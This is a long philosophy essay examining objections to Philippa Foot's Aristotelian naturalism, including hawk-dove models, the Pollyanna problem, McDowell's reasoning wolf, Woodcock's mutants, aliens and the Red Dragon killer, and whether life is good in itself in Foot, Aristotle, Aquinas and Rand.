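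Andreou also cites evidence that ordinary people are less consistent than talk of virtues suggests. In a 1972 experiment, 87.5 per cent of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, but only 4 per cent of those who had found nothing did. The experiment had only 41 subjects, and a later attempt to repeat it found no such effect. In any case, Foot can accept that most people are inconsistent, since she allows defects to be common. She has more difficulty showing that this inconsistency is a defect, since it seems to serve survival and reproduction.

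Foot has a partial answer. Hrdy's explanation shows at most that favouring sons can leave a mother with more descendants, and Foot denies that having descendants is the ultimate good for humans. The starving girl is also human, and a practice that kills her can hardly be good for her. But if having descendants doesn't settle what is good for humans, Foot can't use it to show that justice is good either.

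The girl also brings out a difference between the moths and the shumans. A caterpillar that looks like a twig takes nothing from one that looks like a catkin, whereas unjust shumans presumably exploit just ones. A better comparison would be a species in which one type exploits the other.

### Hawks and doves

Biologists study such species with a simple model called the hawk-dove game, in which "hawk" and "dove" are names for two ways of behaving within a species. For example, two animals might meet over food worth 2 units of reproductive success. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury lowers its reproductive success by 4 units. A dove never fights.

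When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 2 or losing 4, so each averages ½ × 2 − ½ × 4 = −1. A hawk that meets a dove takes all the food, while two doves share it.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −1 | 2 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk averages −*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − 3*p*, and a dove averages 1 − *p*. When hawks are rare, they do better than doves and become more common. Once they are very common, they mostly meet one another and do worse than doves. The population settles where the two averages are equal, at *p* = ½, with half hawks and half doves each averaging 0.5.

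It is hard to say which type is defective, because neither is rarer or less successful than the other. Everyone would average 1 if they were all doves, but that doesn't show that hawks are defective. Elephant seals would also avoid many injuries if no bull ever fought, and fighting is still part of how they live. A population of doves would not last anyway, since the first hawk to appear would get 2 at every meeting.

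The same balance can arise if every animal acts as a hawk half the time and as a dove the other half. The averages do not change, but the species then resembles Andreou's chumans and has no hawkish type to call defective.

Suppose the animals can follow a rule of fighting if they reached the food first and giving way if they came second, and each is first half the time. Each then averages ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, as in a population of doves. A hawk among them takes 2 when it arrives first but has to fight when it arrives second, so it averages ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5. A dove also averages 0.5, because it shares the food when it arrives first and gets nothing when it arrives second. Since both do worse than the animals following the rule, the rule survives.

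This is probably the best answer an Aristotelian can give to Andreou. Humans can agree on rules, as Anscombe stressed in the case of promises, and among people who keep such a rule a hawk harms himself as well as others. The answer is limited because the numbers measure offspring rather than living well, and they support unfair rules just as strongly. If the lower-ranking animal always gives way, it gets 0 at every such meeting, but it would average −1 by fighting, so it has no reason to resist. The population again averages 1, but the same animals always lose.

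### The Pollyanna problem

Many real animals follow a rule of this kind. *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng and colleagues, reports that dominance hierarchies occur in a very wide range of species, including chimpanzees, bonobos and humans. The philosopher Elijah Millgram cites research suggesting that humans want high rank "to a degree not compatible with justice of any kind". If so, someone who asks what is characteristic of humans might agree with Callicles.

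Millgram's complaint is known as the Pollyanna problem, after the heroine of a 1913 children's novel who finds something to be glad about in everything. Critics charge that Foot and her followers notice cooperation and parental love, declare them characteristic of humans, and treat cruelty and domination as defects without showing that these play no part in human life. Woodcock adds that in models of how altruism evolves, the most effective protection against free riders often includes hostility to outsiders. He concludes that Foot's account either recommends things that are plainly wrong or avoids this by relying on an unacknowledged moral standard that does not come from nature. He finds a similar optimism in Hursthouse, who writes that "believing that human nature is harmonious is part of the virtue of hope".

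Researchers strongly dispute some of what Millgram cites, especially the claim that men evolved to commit rape in certain circumstances. Hrdy herself has also given Foot's side some support. Bloomfield (2022), in *Naturalistic Moral Realism and Evolutionary Biology*, suggests that the best human parents are brave, well-tempered, fair and wise, and that their children are the most likely to flourish. Hrdy told him that recent studies of child-rearing among hunter-gatherers generally fit this idea, and that she would add tolerance to the list.

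But it would be surprising if research on human evolution supported exactly the traits that people already consider virtues. Aristotelians therefore usually deny that this research could settle which traits are virtues. Thompson says that he might find out through a telescope that Martians think and act on reasons, but he doesn't need one to know this about humans, because he is human. Lott takes the point further in another 2012 article, which Moosavi discusses. Humans characteristically pursue what they need by reasoning about it, so understanding human life requires knowing what is a good reason for what. Knowing this takes practical wisdom, which scientists don't have simply by being scientists. A biologist can explain how some mothers have more descendants by starving their daughters, but it takes practical wisdom to see that having more descendants is no reason to starve them.

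The reply is convincing about the starving girl, since hardly anyone would look up the reproductive statistics before condemning what happened to her. But if the reply is right, it is much less clear that Foot has found morality in nature. Moosavi presents this as a dilemma for Foot, who argues that natural goodness is part of nature and that moral goodness is natural goodness in humans. If biology determines what is naturally good, natural goodness clearly belongs to nature, but it probably isn't the same as moral goodness. If practical wisdom determines it, the two match, but good reasons are no more obviously part of nature than morality is.

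Moosavi's solution is to make a weaker claim, that moral judgements are natural because they have the same form as judgements about oaks and owls, not because anyone can derive them from biology. So it matters to her whether biologists need the idea of flourishing when they study plants and animals. If they do, judging that a man is unjust is like judging that an oak has shallow roots. Otherwise, moral judgements resemble something people merely imagine in oaks. But Callicles can make judgements of this form just as well, as Thompson admitted.

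Jordan, replying to Woodcock, accepts that Foot's standard for humans does not come from what is typical of them, but denies that this is a weakness, because he thinks she was not trying to prove which human traits are good. This protects her from the charge of choosing her evidence selectively, since the standard does not rest on that evidence. But her theory then offers little to anyone who sincerely doubts that justice is a virtue. Foot could still tell a Nazi that he was wrong, but she could not support this with facts about human beings that he already accepts.

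Land is more pessimistic and concludes that Foot's followers cannot get the well-informed knowledge of the human species that her account requires. A trait can be widespread in humans and contribute to their good only by accident, so observing that it is common and helpful does not show that it is part of how humans live. And since Foot treats the human good as its own kind of good, it is unclear what would count as contributing to it.

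Relying on knowledge from the inside also limits what humans can say about other species. Through Thompson's telescope we might see that intelligent termites eat their injured and that this keeps the colony fed. We could not see whether they had good reason to do it, so we could not justifiably call it right for them, as Wilson did, or wrong. The termite scholar would claim to know from the inside that it was right. The problem would be worse among Andreou's shumans, because the just and the unjust would both consult their knowledge of the life form they share and reach different answers.

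## A wolf that gains reason, rational aliens, and a killer who denies being human

In *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), the philosopher John McDowell imagines a wolf that, unlike Foot's, can ask why it should hunt. It still feels drawn to join the pack, but it can now think of alternatives, such as resting in the shade and eating what the others kill. If someone tells it that wolves need to hunt together, it can agree and still ask why that should matter to its own decision.

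Part of the difficulty is that wolves may need to cooperate even if this wolf does not, which is the gap Andreou found in Foot's argument about justice. Hendley (2009), in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons*, gives Foot some help by noting that "don't smoke" is good advice even though a few people smoke all their lives and stay healthy, through luck or unusual genes. But Hendley would make an exception for people with the protective genes, and the wolf may have equally good evidence that it is an exception, because it has watched a large pack kill elk without its help.

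McDowell's main point would hold even if Foot could close that gap. If this wolf would be a worse wolf for staying in the shade, it could still ask why it should care. An animal without reason follows its inclinations, but one with reason can step back from any inclination and consider whether to act on it. McDowell concludes that facts about the species then lose their authority over the individual and become one more thing for it to think about.

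Foot's answer, as Voorhoeve explains it, is that acting on moral reasons is part of being rational. Someone who asks why he should be moral is then asking why he should do what is rational, and no further reason can be given for that. This would be a good reply to a wolf that admitted it had reason to hunt and still asked for another. But McDowell's wolf is asking whether the needs of wolves give it any reason to hunt.

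Gel (2026), in *Objectively Wrong!*, argues that every human has a reason to be moral because every human necessarily wants to flourish. People have a reason to follow advice to eat vegetables only if they want to be healthy. Gel thinks moral requirements also depend on a desire, but feel unconditional because no human can lack the desire to flourish. So if murder is contrary to human flourishing, no human ought to murder.

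The wolf could accept a similar argument about hunting only if it already agreed about what flourishing is. It can't help wanting its life to go well, but it is asking whether living as good wolves do would achieve that. Gel follows Aristotle in distinguishing what is good for someone from what only seems good, so the wolf might be mistaken. But someone would still have to show that free meat and a morning's rest only seem good for the wolf, and the pack's need for hunters doesn't show this.

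### A second nature

McDowell thinks it is a mistake to look for an argument that would work on any reasoning creature, whatever its upbringing, and he doesn't conclude that the wolf should stay in the shade. Humans are born with certain needs and impulses, and then acquire what he calls a second nature, meaning habits of feeling, noticing and judging that eventually come naturally to them. A small child gives up the swing because a parent makes her. Some years later she gives it up because she sees another child waiting, without first consulting a theory of what humans need. On McDowell's view she doesn't need to, because her upbringing has taught her to recognise a reason that was there all along.

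She can still revise what her parents taught her. McDowell borrows the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of people revising their beliefs to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, who can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. A woman who grew up keeping servants waiting might notice how much she resents waiting herself, and find nothing in the rest of her outlook that justifies treating them differently. Facts about human needs can inform this thinking, but McDowell denies that they can replace it, because she still has to judge how much each fact matters.

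It is debatable whether McDowell's appeal to second nature grounds ethics in nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), "moral naturalism" usually means the view that moral facts are natural facts. McDowell can say that nothing supernatural happens when a child learns to take turns, and that acquiring a second nature is as normal for humans as growing teeth. But people acquire very different second natures. Herodotus's Callatiae learned to see eating a dead father as a duty, while the Greeks learned to see it as an outrage. So McDowell seems to have made the social-nature objection worse, since two human upbringings are now enough to raise it, rather than two species.

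*Second Nature, Phronesis, and Ethical Outlooks* offers a solution by separating two things that McDowell calls second nature. One is the ethical outlook of a particular culture, and the other is practical wisdom, which stays the same while outlooks vary. A wise Greek and a wise Callatian might then both recognise what a son owes his father but act on it differently. This is plausible, but it requires an explanation of why wisdom is the same in both places. The obvious explanation is that humans everywhere have much the same needs, which brings back Foot's theory.

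Hendley argues similarly that McDowell needs something like Foot's naturalism if he wants moral reasons to be real. One of Hendley's examples is a play from the 2009 Super Bowl, in which a receiver ran most of the length of the field out of bounds to tackle an opponent who had intercepted the ball. The rules allowed it, and the other team's fans criticised the rules in Neurath's way, from inside the game. They may have been right that a different rule would make the game better. But people invented American football and could play it differently or not at all. If moral criticism only improves a practice from inside, it is hard to say how ethics differs from football. Foot can answer that humans need something like promises to live well, but don't need football.

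So McDowell and Foot may each need the other's account. Foot can explain why some upbringings are better for humans than others, but she has no argument that would move a reasoning wolf whose upbringing had left it indifferent to the pack.

### The first bird that could not fly

McDowell's wolf accepts that it is a wolf. In *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, Woodcock (2018) asks how Foot's followers decide which kind an individual belongs to, and therefore which standards apply to it.

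Woodcock begins with mutants, noting that every trait now normal in a species was once rare. Emus cannot fly, but their ancestors could. If a chick with unusually small wings had hatched among those ancestors, it would have been defective by the standards of its kind, yet an emu with the same wings today would be normal. Woodcock finds this counterintuitive, and more so in the human case. One of our early ancestors presumably had more sympathy than was then normal, and it seems wrong to call that animal defective for a trait we now admire.

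Foot holds that statements about how a species lives are true of it at a particular time, so she would accept the result about the chick. The result seems less strange when compared with a change in traffic rules. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, driving on the right became correct, though it had been dangerous the day before. Similarly, small wings could be disastrous for a bird whose flock feeds in the treetops but harmless to a bird that feeds on the ground.

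Many mutants would not count as defective on Foot's account anyway. A meerkat that warned others of predators more loudly than the rest would still have everything meerkats need. The same is probably true of the ancestor with extra sympathy, unless it gave away so much food that it starved.

Woodcock's harder examples are mutants that succeed in a new way. Vervet monkeys have a special alarm call for eagles. The first vervet to make one was doing something new, rather than doing better what vervets already did. An Aristotelian can't call a mutation good merely because it leads to more offspring, since this would replace the idea of a characteristic way of living with survival by any means. It also seems wrong to call the alarm call good only once most vervets make it.

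According to Woodcock, Foot's followers can best reply by drawing on Thompson's point that nobody can describe an animal without some idea of its life form. Once naturalists think of emus as flightless birds, small wings look like a sensible use of limited resources rather than a defect. Woodcock takes this to mean that we in some sense create the standards. Thompson's own example doesn't support going that far, because his naturalist had to stop calling her umbrella jelly deformed once she found reefs full of them.

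### What we would owe a visitor from Mars

Woodcock next considers a species of rational aliens. Foot's standards for practical reason apply to humans, so they do not directly determine whether an alien ought to be honest or just. This seems odd if the aliens talk, trade and raise children much as we do.

One reply is that the same standards bind every creature capable of practical reason. Immanuel Kant held a view like this, and Woodcock thinks that an Aristotelian who adopts it has given up the theory, because the argument would then work without facts about human life. The other reply is that each species has its own standards, which probably overlap when species live in similar ways. Woodcock finds this reply adequate, though he notes that some aliens might be too different from us for any overlap. Foot's followers can hardly object to this, since they often say that their view is species-relative.

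Humans would also have to decide how to treat the aliens, a question Thompson takes up in *What Is It to Wrong Someone?* (2004). Unlike merely acting badly, wronging someone involves two parties. If Anna owes Ben ten pounds, Ben has a claim on Anna, and these are two descriptions of the same fact. Thompson argues that such a relation can exist only if both parties belong to a group whose members normally, and not by coincidence, come to understand it.

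Thompson illustrates this with the Lombards and the Schlombards, two peoples on opposite sides of the Alps who have never met. By coincidence, they have developed the same language and the same law of contract, including the ceremony that seals a bargain. A Lombard and a Schlombard meet on a mountain pass and perform the ceremony. Thompson says they have not made a contract but are "like ships passing in a juridical night", because one believes that Lombard law now binds them both and the other believes that Schlombard law does.

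Moral claims also need something that joins the parties, and Thompson considers three candidates:

- **A shared custom**, as in Hume. People outside the custom would then have no claims of justice on those inside it. Hume thought benevolence would protect them, but a benevolent person might kill a few stubborn foreigners to bring better customs to the rest.
- **A shared life form**, as in Aristotle and Foot. This covers all humans, including strangers with whom we share no customs, but it leaves out Martians.
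- **Shared reason**, as in Kant. This seems to include everyone, but creatures on different planets could come to reason independently. Some might never form the idea of a right, and if others did, it would be by luck, as with the Schlombards.

The last difficulty weakens the Kantian alternative that Woodcock contrasts with Foot's view. Wilson's termite scholar can reason as well as we can but sees no value in individual rights. A Kantian would have to show that the termite contradicts itself, since our horror at its views is not enough.

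Thompson grants that an Aristotelian can't say that we would wrong a Martian by killing it when we first met. Humans and Martians might later create customs that bound them both. Until then, he suggests, virtues other than justice might protect the Martian, though he admits that his replies are perhaps not completely satisfying. Compassion would stop most people from killing a frightened Martian for fun, but it is less clear that it would stop them from killing one Martian to save five others. Thompson thought Hume could not rule out that sort of killing when the victims were foreigners. He replies that twentieth-century history has made it as good as certain that humans must not kill one another for the sake of some beautiful future, whereas our intuitions about Martians come from science fiction.

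### The killer who says he is not a man

Woodcock's last example comes from Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon* (1981). Francis Dolarhyde murders people because he believes he is turning into the dragon in a painting by William Blake. He tells a victim that he began as a man but has become "Other and More than a man", and he thinks his victims matter no more than slugs.

If each kind has its own standards, and Dolarhyde is no longer human, then human standards do not apply to him. Killing people might be part of how dragons live, as killing hyenas is part of how lions live. Any doctor could confirm that he is a deluded human being, but Woodcock argues that Foot's followers can't use this reply, because they responded to the mutant case by denying that biological facts are decisive. If people interpret their own life form, it is hard to see what prevents Dolarhyde from interpreting his.

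The three cases together make a trilemma:

1. If observable traits settle what is good for a kind, mutants are defective for having traits that later become its norm.
2. If reason alone settles it, the theory covers aliens but has turned into Kant's.
3. If people interpret their own life form, and each life form has its own standards, a murderer can exempt himself.

Woodcock complains that each reply works alone but makes another problem worse, and he compares arguing with Foot's followers to whack-a-mole. He thinks they treat the human species as an ordinary biological kind when they need to count Dolarhyde as a member, and as something we interpret when the biology doesn't suit their argument.

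Thompson answers this well in the same essay on wronging. He holds that an individual belongs to a life form because it descends from earlier members by reproduction. Creatures on a distant planet who matched us in every detail would therefore not be human, and Dolarhyde, whose parents were human, is human whatever he believes. Thompson also says that who shares our life form is an empirical question. So an Aristotelian can let biology settle who is human without letting it settle what is good for humans, just as a birth certificate can prove that someone is a British citizen without establishing what British citizens may do.

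Gennady McCracken answered Woodcock along similar lines in 2021, using the work of Alasdair MacIntyre, an Aristotelian who bases the virtues partly on the fact that humans are vulnerable animals who depend on one another. McCracken calls someone like Dolarhyde a moral outsider, and argues from an empirical classification of living things that such a person still has the responsibilities of a human being. This fits MacIntyre's theory well, since Dolarhyde was once a helpless infant who survived because other people fed him.

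Descent alone can't determine what kind a creature belongs to, since new species descend from old ones. The first flightless emu had ancestors that flew, and Dolarhyde could likewise claim to be the first dragon. But a new kind requires a population that lives and breeds in a new way over many generations, not just one emu with small wings, and nobody can create such a population by announcing it. Foot and Thompson would treat Dolarhyde much as Moosavi thinks they would treat the two-legged goat, as a defective individual rather than a type of his own. They would be right about Dolarhyde, though perhaps too harsh on the goat.

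It would not apply to a real species of dragons that had lived by killing humans for a million years. If killing us were necessary for their good, Foot would have to say that a dragon that killed was not defective. Woodcock's example therefore causes the most trouble when the killer is a real dragon rather than a deluded man, which makes it another case of rational aliens.

Dolarhyde could also concede that he is human and ask why this should matter to him, which is the question McDowell's wolf asked. Woodcock distinguishes this from his own question of why someone must count himself as human at all. Descent answers only Woodcock's question. Kantians claim an advantage here because they hold that the norms of practical reason bind anyone who uses it, and Dolarhyde already uses it when he plans his murders and offers reasons for them. A critic can reply that he might care no more about being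 a proper agent than about being a proper human. Kantians also have to show that practical reason forbids murder and not just muddled planning.

Foot's followers could accept that moral requirements bind only people who identify with the human species, but Woodcock doubts that many would. They would have to give up something Foot wanted to be able to say, which is that the Nazis had reason to act differently whether or not they cared. The theory would also fail to change Dolarhyde's mind, but that is not the problem, because no theory could do that.

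### A being made to be ignorant

Even if we are certain what kind of being an individual is, the standards of that kind might be bad. Mark Murphy, a philosopher who works on ethics and religion, suggested in 2011 that a lesser god might design a being that would be defective if it gained knowledge, made a friend or appreciated something beautiful. Its ignorance would meet the standard of its kind, but Murphy thinks nobody would find ignorance admirable in itself. He concludes that there must be more to being good than meeting the standards of one's kind.

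Chan (2022), in *An Ebola-Like Microbe and The Limits of Kind-Based Goodness*, accepts the conclusion but rejects the example, arguing that a kind's standards can't require the mere lack of something. A snake's leglessness is more than a mere lack, because a snake needs to move by bending its body, and legs would make it move badly. Murphy's being, by contrast, has no way of living that knowledge would spoil. If it did, for example because it carried messages that killed any carrier who understood them, its ignorance would start to look sensible.

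The being is also more like a knife than a wolf, because its standards come from the lesser god's plan. Foot derives a wolf's standards from what a wolf needs to live.

Chan gives a different counterexample, a microbe like Ebola that destroys for the sake of destroying. It would be good of its kind but, Chan thinks, plainly bad. Real viruses harm their hosts in the course of reproducing. Foot could reply that pointless destruction is not part of how the microbe lives, since it would not help the microbe survive or reproduce. If the destruction did help it reproduce, the microbe would be like a tiger, which is bad for the people it eats without being a bad tiger.

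Many people would still say that the world would be better without such a microbe. Foot distrusted talk of a better world, but as Chan explains, she allowed that a benevolent person aims at good states of affairs. Foot could therefore say that any benevolent human would want to get rid of the microbe. This judgement is made from within human life, a restriction Chan objects to, but it is enough to justify developing a vaccine.

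### Could a species of devils survive?

The best-known popular version of the social-nature objection replaces the microbe with a species of devils. In an online forum thread titled *Devil Species Rejoinder to Aristotelian Ethics*, Bob Ross (2024) asks whether a rational species whose nature was opposed to justice would be good only when it was unjust. One contributor answered that the idea makes no sense, because evil is an absence of good and nothing can aim at an absence, and that even a sadist wants power or pleasure, which are goods of a sort. Ross replied that his devils do pursue a good, their own well-being, by making other creatures suffer, and another contributor said that this described humanity.

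A more promising reply is that no such species could live. The devils would at least need prudence and courage, as someone in the thread pointed out, because a foolish or cowardly devil would soon fail at being wicked. They would also need a good deal of honesty, because a language needs speakers who mostly tell the truth. Suppose a young devil thinks a river is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and asks an older one. If devils tell the truth nine times out of ten, being told that the river is safe makes it 90 per cent likely to be safe. If they tell the truth only half the time, the answer leaves the chance at 50 per cent, so asking is pointless. If they always lied, listeners could reverse whatever they heard, and the next generation would grow up using "safe" to mean "dangerous", which would make the statements true.

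Hursthouse's point about teaching the young applies to devils too, and teaching requires more than honesty. Teachers need food while they teach, so others must share with them or keep bargains with them. This argument rules out a species whose members are unjust to everyone, though it doesn't imply that reason always comes with kindness.

But the argument supports cooperation only where the species depends on it. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates observes that even a gang of robbers will fail if its members keep wronging one another. Robbers who stopped doing so would be better at robbing everyone else. Human history has less tidy examples, such as Athens, which kept slaves even though it had laws, contracts, friendship and philosophy.

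Theories that base justice on mutual need tend to have this limit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Western Theories of Justice* says that Hobbes made justice depend on agreements that civil society needs, and Hume on its usefulness to the public. Hume recognised this limit in his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He says that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice, strictly speaking, would not restrain us.

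MacIntyre's emphasis on dependence gives somewhat more protection to the weak. Everyone has been an infant, and anyone may become ill or old, so members of a species do better if they care for one another without first calculating what they will get back. This gives a human community a good reason to look after people who can never repay it, because the healthy can imagine being in the same position. Among Darwin's bees, a worker will never become a drone, so the workers could care for every sick worker and still drive the drones out each autumn. The argument also doesn't protect a foreigner whom the community will never need.

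Gel thinks the debate over whether morality needs God should now focus on dignity, a worth that all rational beings have and cannot lose. If dignity exists, it would protect the drone, the slave and the Martian. But an Aristotelian can't derive it from the needs of one species, and would have to take it from a view closer to Kant's.

The argument from trust therefore leaves room for devils who are loyal to one another but merciless to outsiders. If their kind lives well that way, Foot can say that we may defend ourselves against them as we would against tigers, but not that they have failed as devils. Unlike tigers, though, they could talk to us, and if they came to rely on humans for food or medicine, they would need our trust. They would then have the same reason to keep their word to us as to one another. They would have no such reason with people who could neither help them nor fight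 back.

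## A life of bare survival, and whether existing is good in itself

Strong legs are good in a wolf because wolves need them to live as wolves do. If a wolf's goodness depends on what it needs in order to live, it seems natural to conclude that living is itself good, since it would be odd to praise the means and care nothing for the end. But "living is good" can mean at least three things:

1. Survival is an end of living things, in the sense that their parts and activities work to keep them alive.
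2. Being alive is good for the one who lives.
3. It is good that the living thing exists.

None of these claims implies the others. A dandelion's long root helps it survive, but a gardener who leaves it in the ground hardly benefits the dandelion. A tyrant's life may be good for him even though everyone else would be better off if he had never been born. And it may be good that an old oak stands in a village square, because people like to sit under it, even if being alive does not benefit the oak.

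Foot and Hursthouse accept that survival is an end of living things, since they judge plants partly by how well they survive. That alone does not show that anyone's life has value.

### When saving a life is a favour

In *Euthanasia*, written long before *Natural Goodness*, Foot (1977) asked why life is normally good for the person who has it. She defined euthanasia as choosing someone's death for that person's own sake, so she had to explain how dying could be better for someone than living on. Sometimes it clearly is, and she had to say why. A drug that keeps a man alive while torturers slowly kill him does him no good. A doctor in a Nazi ghetto might cure a patient, see the guards take him to an extermination camp, and wish for the patient's sake that the disease had killed him.

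Foot rejects the idea that saving a life is usually a benefit because most lives contain more good than bad. Many people have more bad than good in their lives, and we still think that someone who saves them from death does them a service. The philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to correct the balance by counting experience itself as a good, whatever its content. Foot finds this implausible because it implies that even a man being tortured to death gets something good from the experience.

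Wanting to live does not make life a benefit either. Foot quotes Dmitri Panin, who wrote that death from a bullet "would have been bliss" compared with starving in Stalin's labour camps. Yet Panin also noticed that prisoners did not kill themselves and seemed to hold on to life more firmly as it became more desperate. Conversely, a proud man may wish to die because he can't bear to depend on others, although his life still has many good things.

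In Foot's own answer, sunlight is good for a plant because it helps the plant survive, and its goodness can't be explained any further. But she denies that we benefit a plant *by* saving its life. We can benefit an animal that way, as when someone scares off a rabbit's predator. Yet keeping an animal alive while it is unconscious, or in severe and constant pain, does nothing for it, because it can't live in the ordinary way.

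Humans need more than the ability to function. Panin's fellow prisoners dragged themselves out to the forest to work, so in some ways they lived more normally than a paralysed patient in an iron lung. Yet Foot thinks that the patient's life can certainly be good for him and that the prisoners' lives were not good for them. The prisoners lacked the minimum of basic goods that even very hard human lives usually contain. Her examples are not having to work far beyond one's strength, having the support of a family or community, more or less satisfying one's hunger, having hopes for the future and being able to lie down to rest at night. Bedbugs, noise and night-time searches deprived the prisoners even of rest. Nausea or severe depression can deprive a patient of the same goods in a comfortable hospital.

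So bare survival is not good for a human. Foot applies this to patients who are barely conscious, though they can move a little and swallow food. Prolonging their lives does not benefit them, but it does not harm them either unless they are suffering.

This fits our judgements better than adding up good and bad, but Foot calls her discussion "admittedly inadequate". She doesn't say how many of the basic goods a person can lack before life stops being a benefit. A refugee, for example, may have food and a bed but no family and very little hope. Foot also needs "ordinary" to mean what is normal for the species, as when we say the bobcat has four legs even if most bobcats have lost one. If it meant "usual", life in camps like Panin's would count as good once a dictator had put nine-tenths of humanity into them. Her account of benefit therefore already depends on an idea of how humans live.

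She does not make anyone's right to live depend on whether life is good for them. Suppose a retreating army has to leave its wounded to starve or to fall into the hands of a cruel enemy. Shooting them might be a kindness, but if one of them asks to be left alive, his comrades have no right to shoot him.

The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, by contrast, held that an "oyster-like" life would be better than any human life, however wonderful, if it lasted long enough. Such a life has very little consciousness and very slightly more pleasure than pain (Kraut 2024). For example, suppose a splendid human life contains 100 units of good a year for 80 years, or 8,000 in all. An oyster-like life with a hundredth of a unit a year would pass that total after 800,000 years.

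Foot can refuse to do this sum. A human who lived like that would be much like her barely conscious patient, and if such a life is no benefit, extending it to 800,000 years would not make it one. McTaggart could reply that the patient may feel no pleasure, whereas his oyster feels a little. But Foot has a further reason to treat the cases differently, because having very little consciousness is presumably normal for an oyster but a disaster for a human.

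### Aristotle on loving one's existence

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (IX.7), Aristotle says that existence is "to be chosen and loved" by everyone. He is explaining why benefactors love the people they have helped more than those people love them. He compares benefactors to poets, who dote on their poems as if they were their children. We exist by living and acting, he argues, and what a person has made is in a way that person in action, so a poet loves the poem because he loves existing. This is a reason to love an active life, and it would hardly apply to years in a coma.

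Two chapters later (IX.9), Aristotle asks whether a happy person needs friends, and says that life is good by nature. For an animal, living means being able to perceive, and for a human it means being able to perceive or think. An ability exists to be used, so living in the full sense is actually perceiving or thinking. Someone who sees or walks is aware of doing so, and is therefore aware of being alive. This awareness is pleasant because life is a good thing to have. A friend is another self, so a good person finds a friend's existence desirable in nearly the same way as his own.

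Aristotle adds that we must not judge by a wicked and corrupt life, or by a life spent in pain, because he thinks the good has a definite order that such lives lack. This exception is awkward for a claim about what is good *by nature*, but he can say, much as Foot would, that he means human life when it goes as it should.

Aristotle and Foot would not exclude the same lives, however. Foot thinks life can be good for someone who suffers a lot of pain, and her list of basic goods does not mention virtue. A thief who is saved from drowning has presumably gained something. Aristotle claims (IX.4) that people who have done many terrible things come to hate life and even kill themselves. Some of them may, but the Black Sea tribes he called brutish apparently enjoyed what they did. To exclude them, he has to say that their lives were not good for them even if they thought otherwise. We would then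 have to know which lives are corrupt before we could say whether being alive is good for someone.

All this concerns what a life is worth to the person living it, or to a friend. In *Generation of Animals* (II.1), Aristotle goes further and says that being is better than not being, and living better than not living. He uses this claim to explain why animals reproduce, but does not argue for it there.

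### Being and goodness in Aquinas

Aquinas does argue for it. Stump (2024), in *Aquinas On Being, Goodness, And Divine Simplicity*, regards his view of being and goodness as the foundation of his ethics, and as one that critics have found missing from some modern theories of virtue. The main argument, in the *Summa Theologiae* (I.5.1), has four steps:

1. To be good is to be desirable.
2. A thing is desirable so far as it is complete, since everything desires its own completion.
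3. A thing is complete so far as it is actual, meaning that it has become what it could be.
4. A thing is actual so far as it has being.

Aquinas concludes that "being" and "goodness" differ in meaning but refer to the same thing, much as "the morning star" and "the evening star" both name Venus.

Aquinas holds that merely existing makes a person good only in some respect. To be good without qualification, a person must also have the perfections that complete a human being, including the virtues. This is his answer to the objection that a murderer exists just as much as a saint does. On this view, a life of bare survival would have some goodness in it, but not much.

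On this view, evil is the lack of something that a thing of that kind ought to have. Blindness is an evil in a human but not in a stone, because humans should be able to see. If every lack were an evil, a man would be bad for not having the strength of a lion (I.48.3). This account of evil is close to Foot's idea of a natural defect.

Aquinas also says that self-preservation is the first natural inclination (I-II 94.2). Humans share it with everything that exists, and they share with other animals the inclination to mate and raise young. As rational beings, they are also inclined to seek the truth about God and to live in society. Self-preservation comes first because it is the most widely shared, not because it matters most, so Aquinas is not advising anyone to survive no matter what. He even allows that someone may desire not to exist when only that would remove some evil (I.5.2). That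 would explain how Panin could think of a bullet as bliss, although Aquinas still considered suicide wrong.

Suppose Yudkowsky's Babyeaters existed. They think, cooperate, love their children and build ships, and Aquinas would count all of that as good. It would not follow that they act well when they eat their children. Aquinas holds that an action is good only if it has everything it should have (I-II 18.1). He gives the example of a blind man who can walk because he has the power of walking, but stumbles because he lacks sight. In the same way, a Babyeater parent might show courage and self-control in eating a child, while the act still lacked something it should have, such as regard for the child.

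But this depends on whether a Babyeater *should* have regard for its child. If evil is the lack of what belongs to a creature of that kind, then the claim that being and goodness are the same can't show that mercy belongs to Babyeaters. Aquinas would need a further claim, perhaps that every rational animal is inclined to live in society and so ought not to harm those it lives with. His metaphysics can explain why it is good that Babyeaters exist, but it doesn't answer the objection that morality would differ for a different social species.

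### Rand's indestructible robot

The novelist Ayn Rand, who considered Aristotle the greatest philosopher, tried to connect life and value without God. In *The Objectivist Ethics*, Rand (1964) defines a value as "that which one acts to gain and/or keep". She asks the reader to imagine an immortal robot that moves and acts but that nothing can damage or change. Nothing could be good or bad for this robot, so it would have no values. A living thing has values because it will die unless it acts. Rand concludes that only living things can have values and that each organism's own life is its ultimate value.

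Rand's robot example may prove less than she thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) points out that it shows only that something *indestructible* has no values. Real robots break down, and a broken robot can't do its job, so by similar reasoning some things could have values without being alive.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised a more basic objection in 1971. *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (Forrester, 2015), a blog post that defends Rand, explains it. Even if only living things can have values, it does not follow that life is a value. One could try to fill the gap by adding that it is valuable to have values, and that whatever this requires is valuable too. But people would value a cure for cancer only if cancer existed, so this principle would make cancer valuable.

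One could instead say that only what *all* values require is valuable. That excludes cancer, since people could still value many other things without it. But if an indestructible being can have no values, then all values require that the valuer can be destroyed. The revised principle would then make mortality valuable, which is not what Rand wanted to prove.

Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value*, explains that for Rand the idea of value depends on the idea of life, just as the idea of a funeral depends on the idea of death. The comparison supports Nozick, because a person can value something without valuing what it depends on. A woman can want her father to have a fine funeral without being glad that he died.

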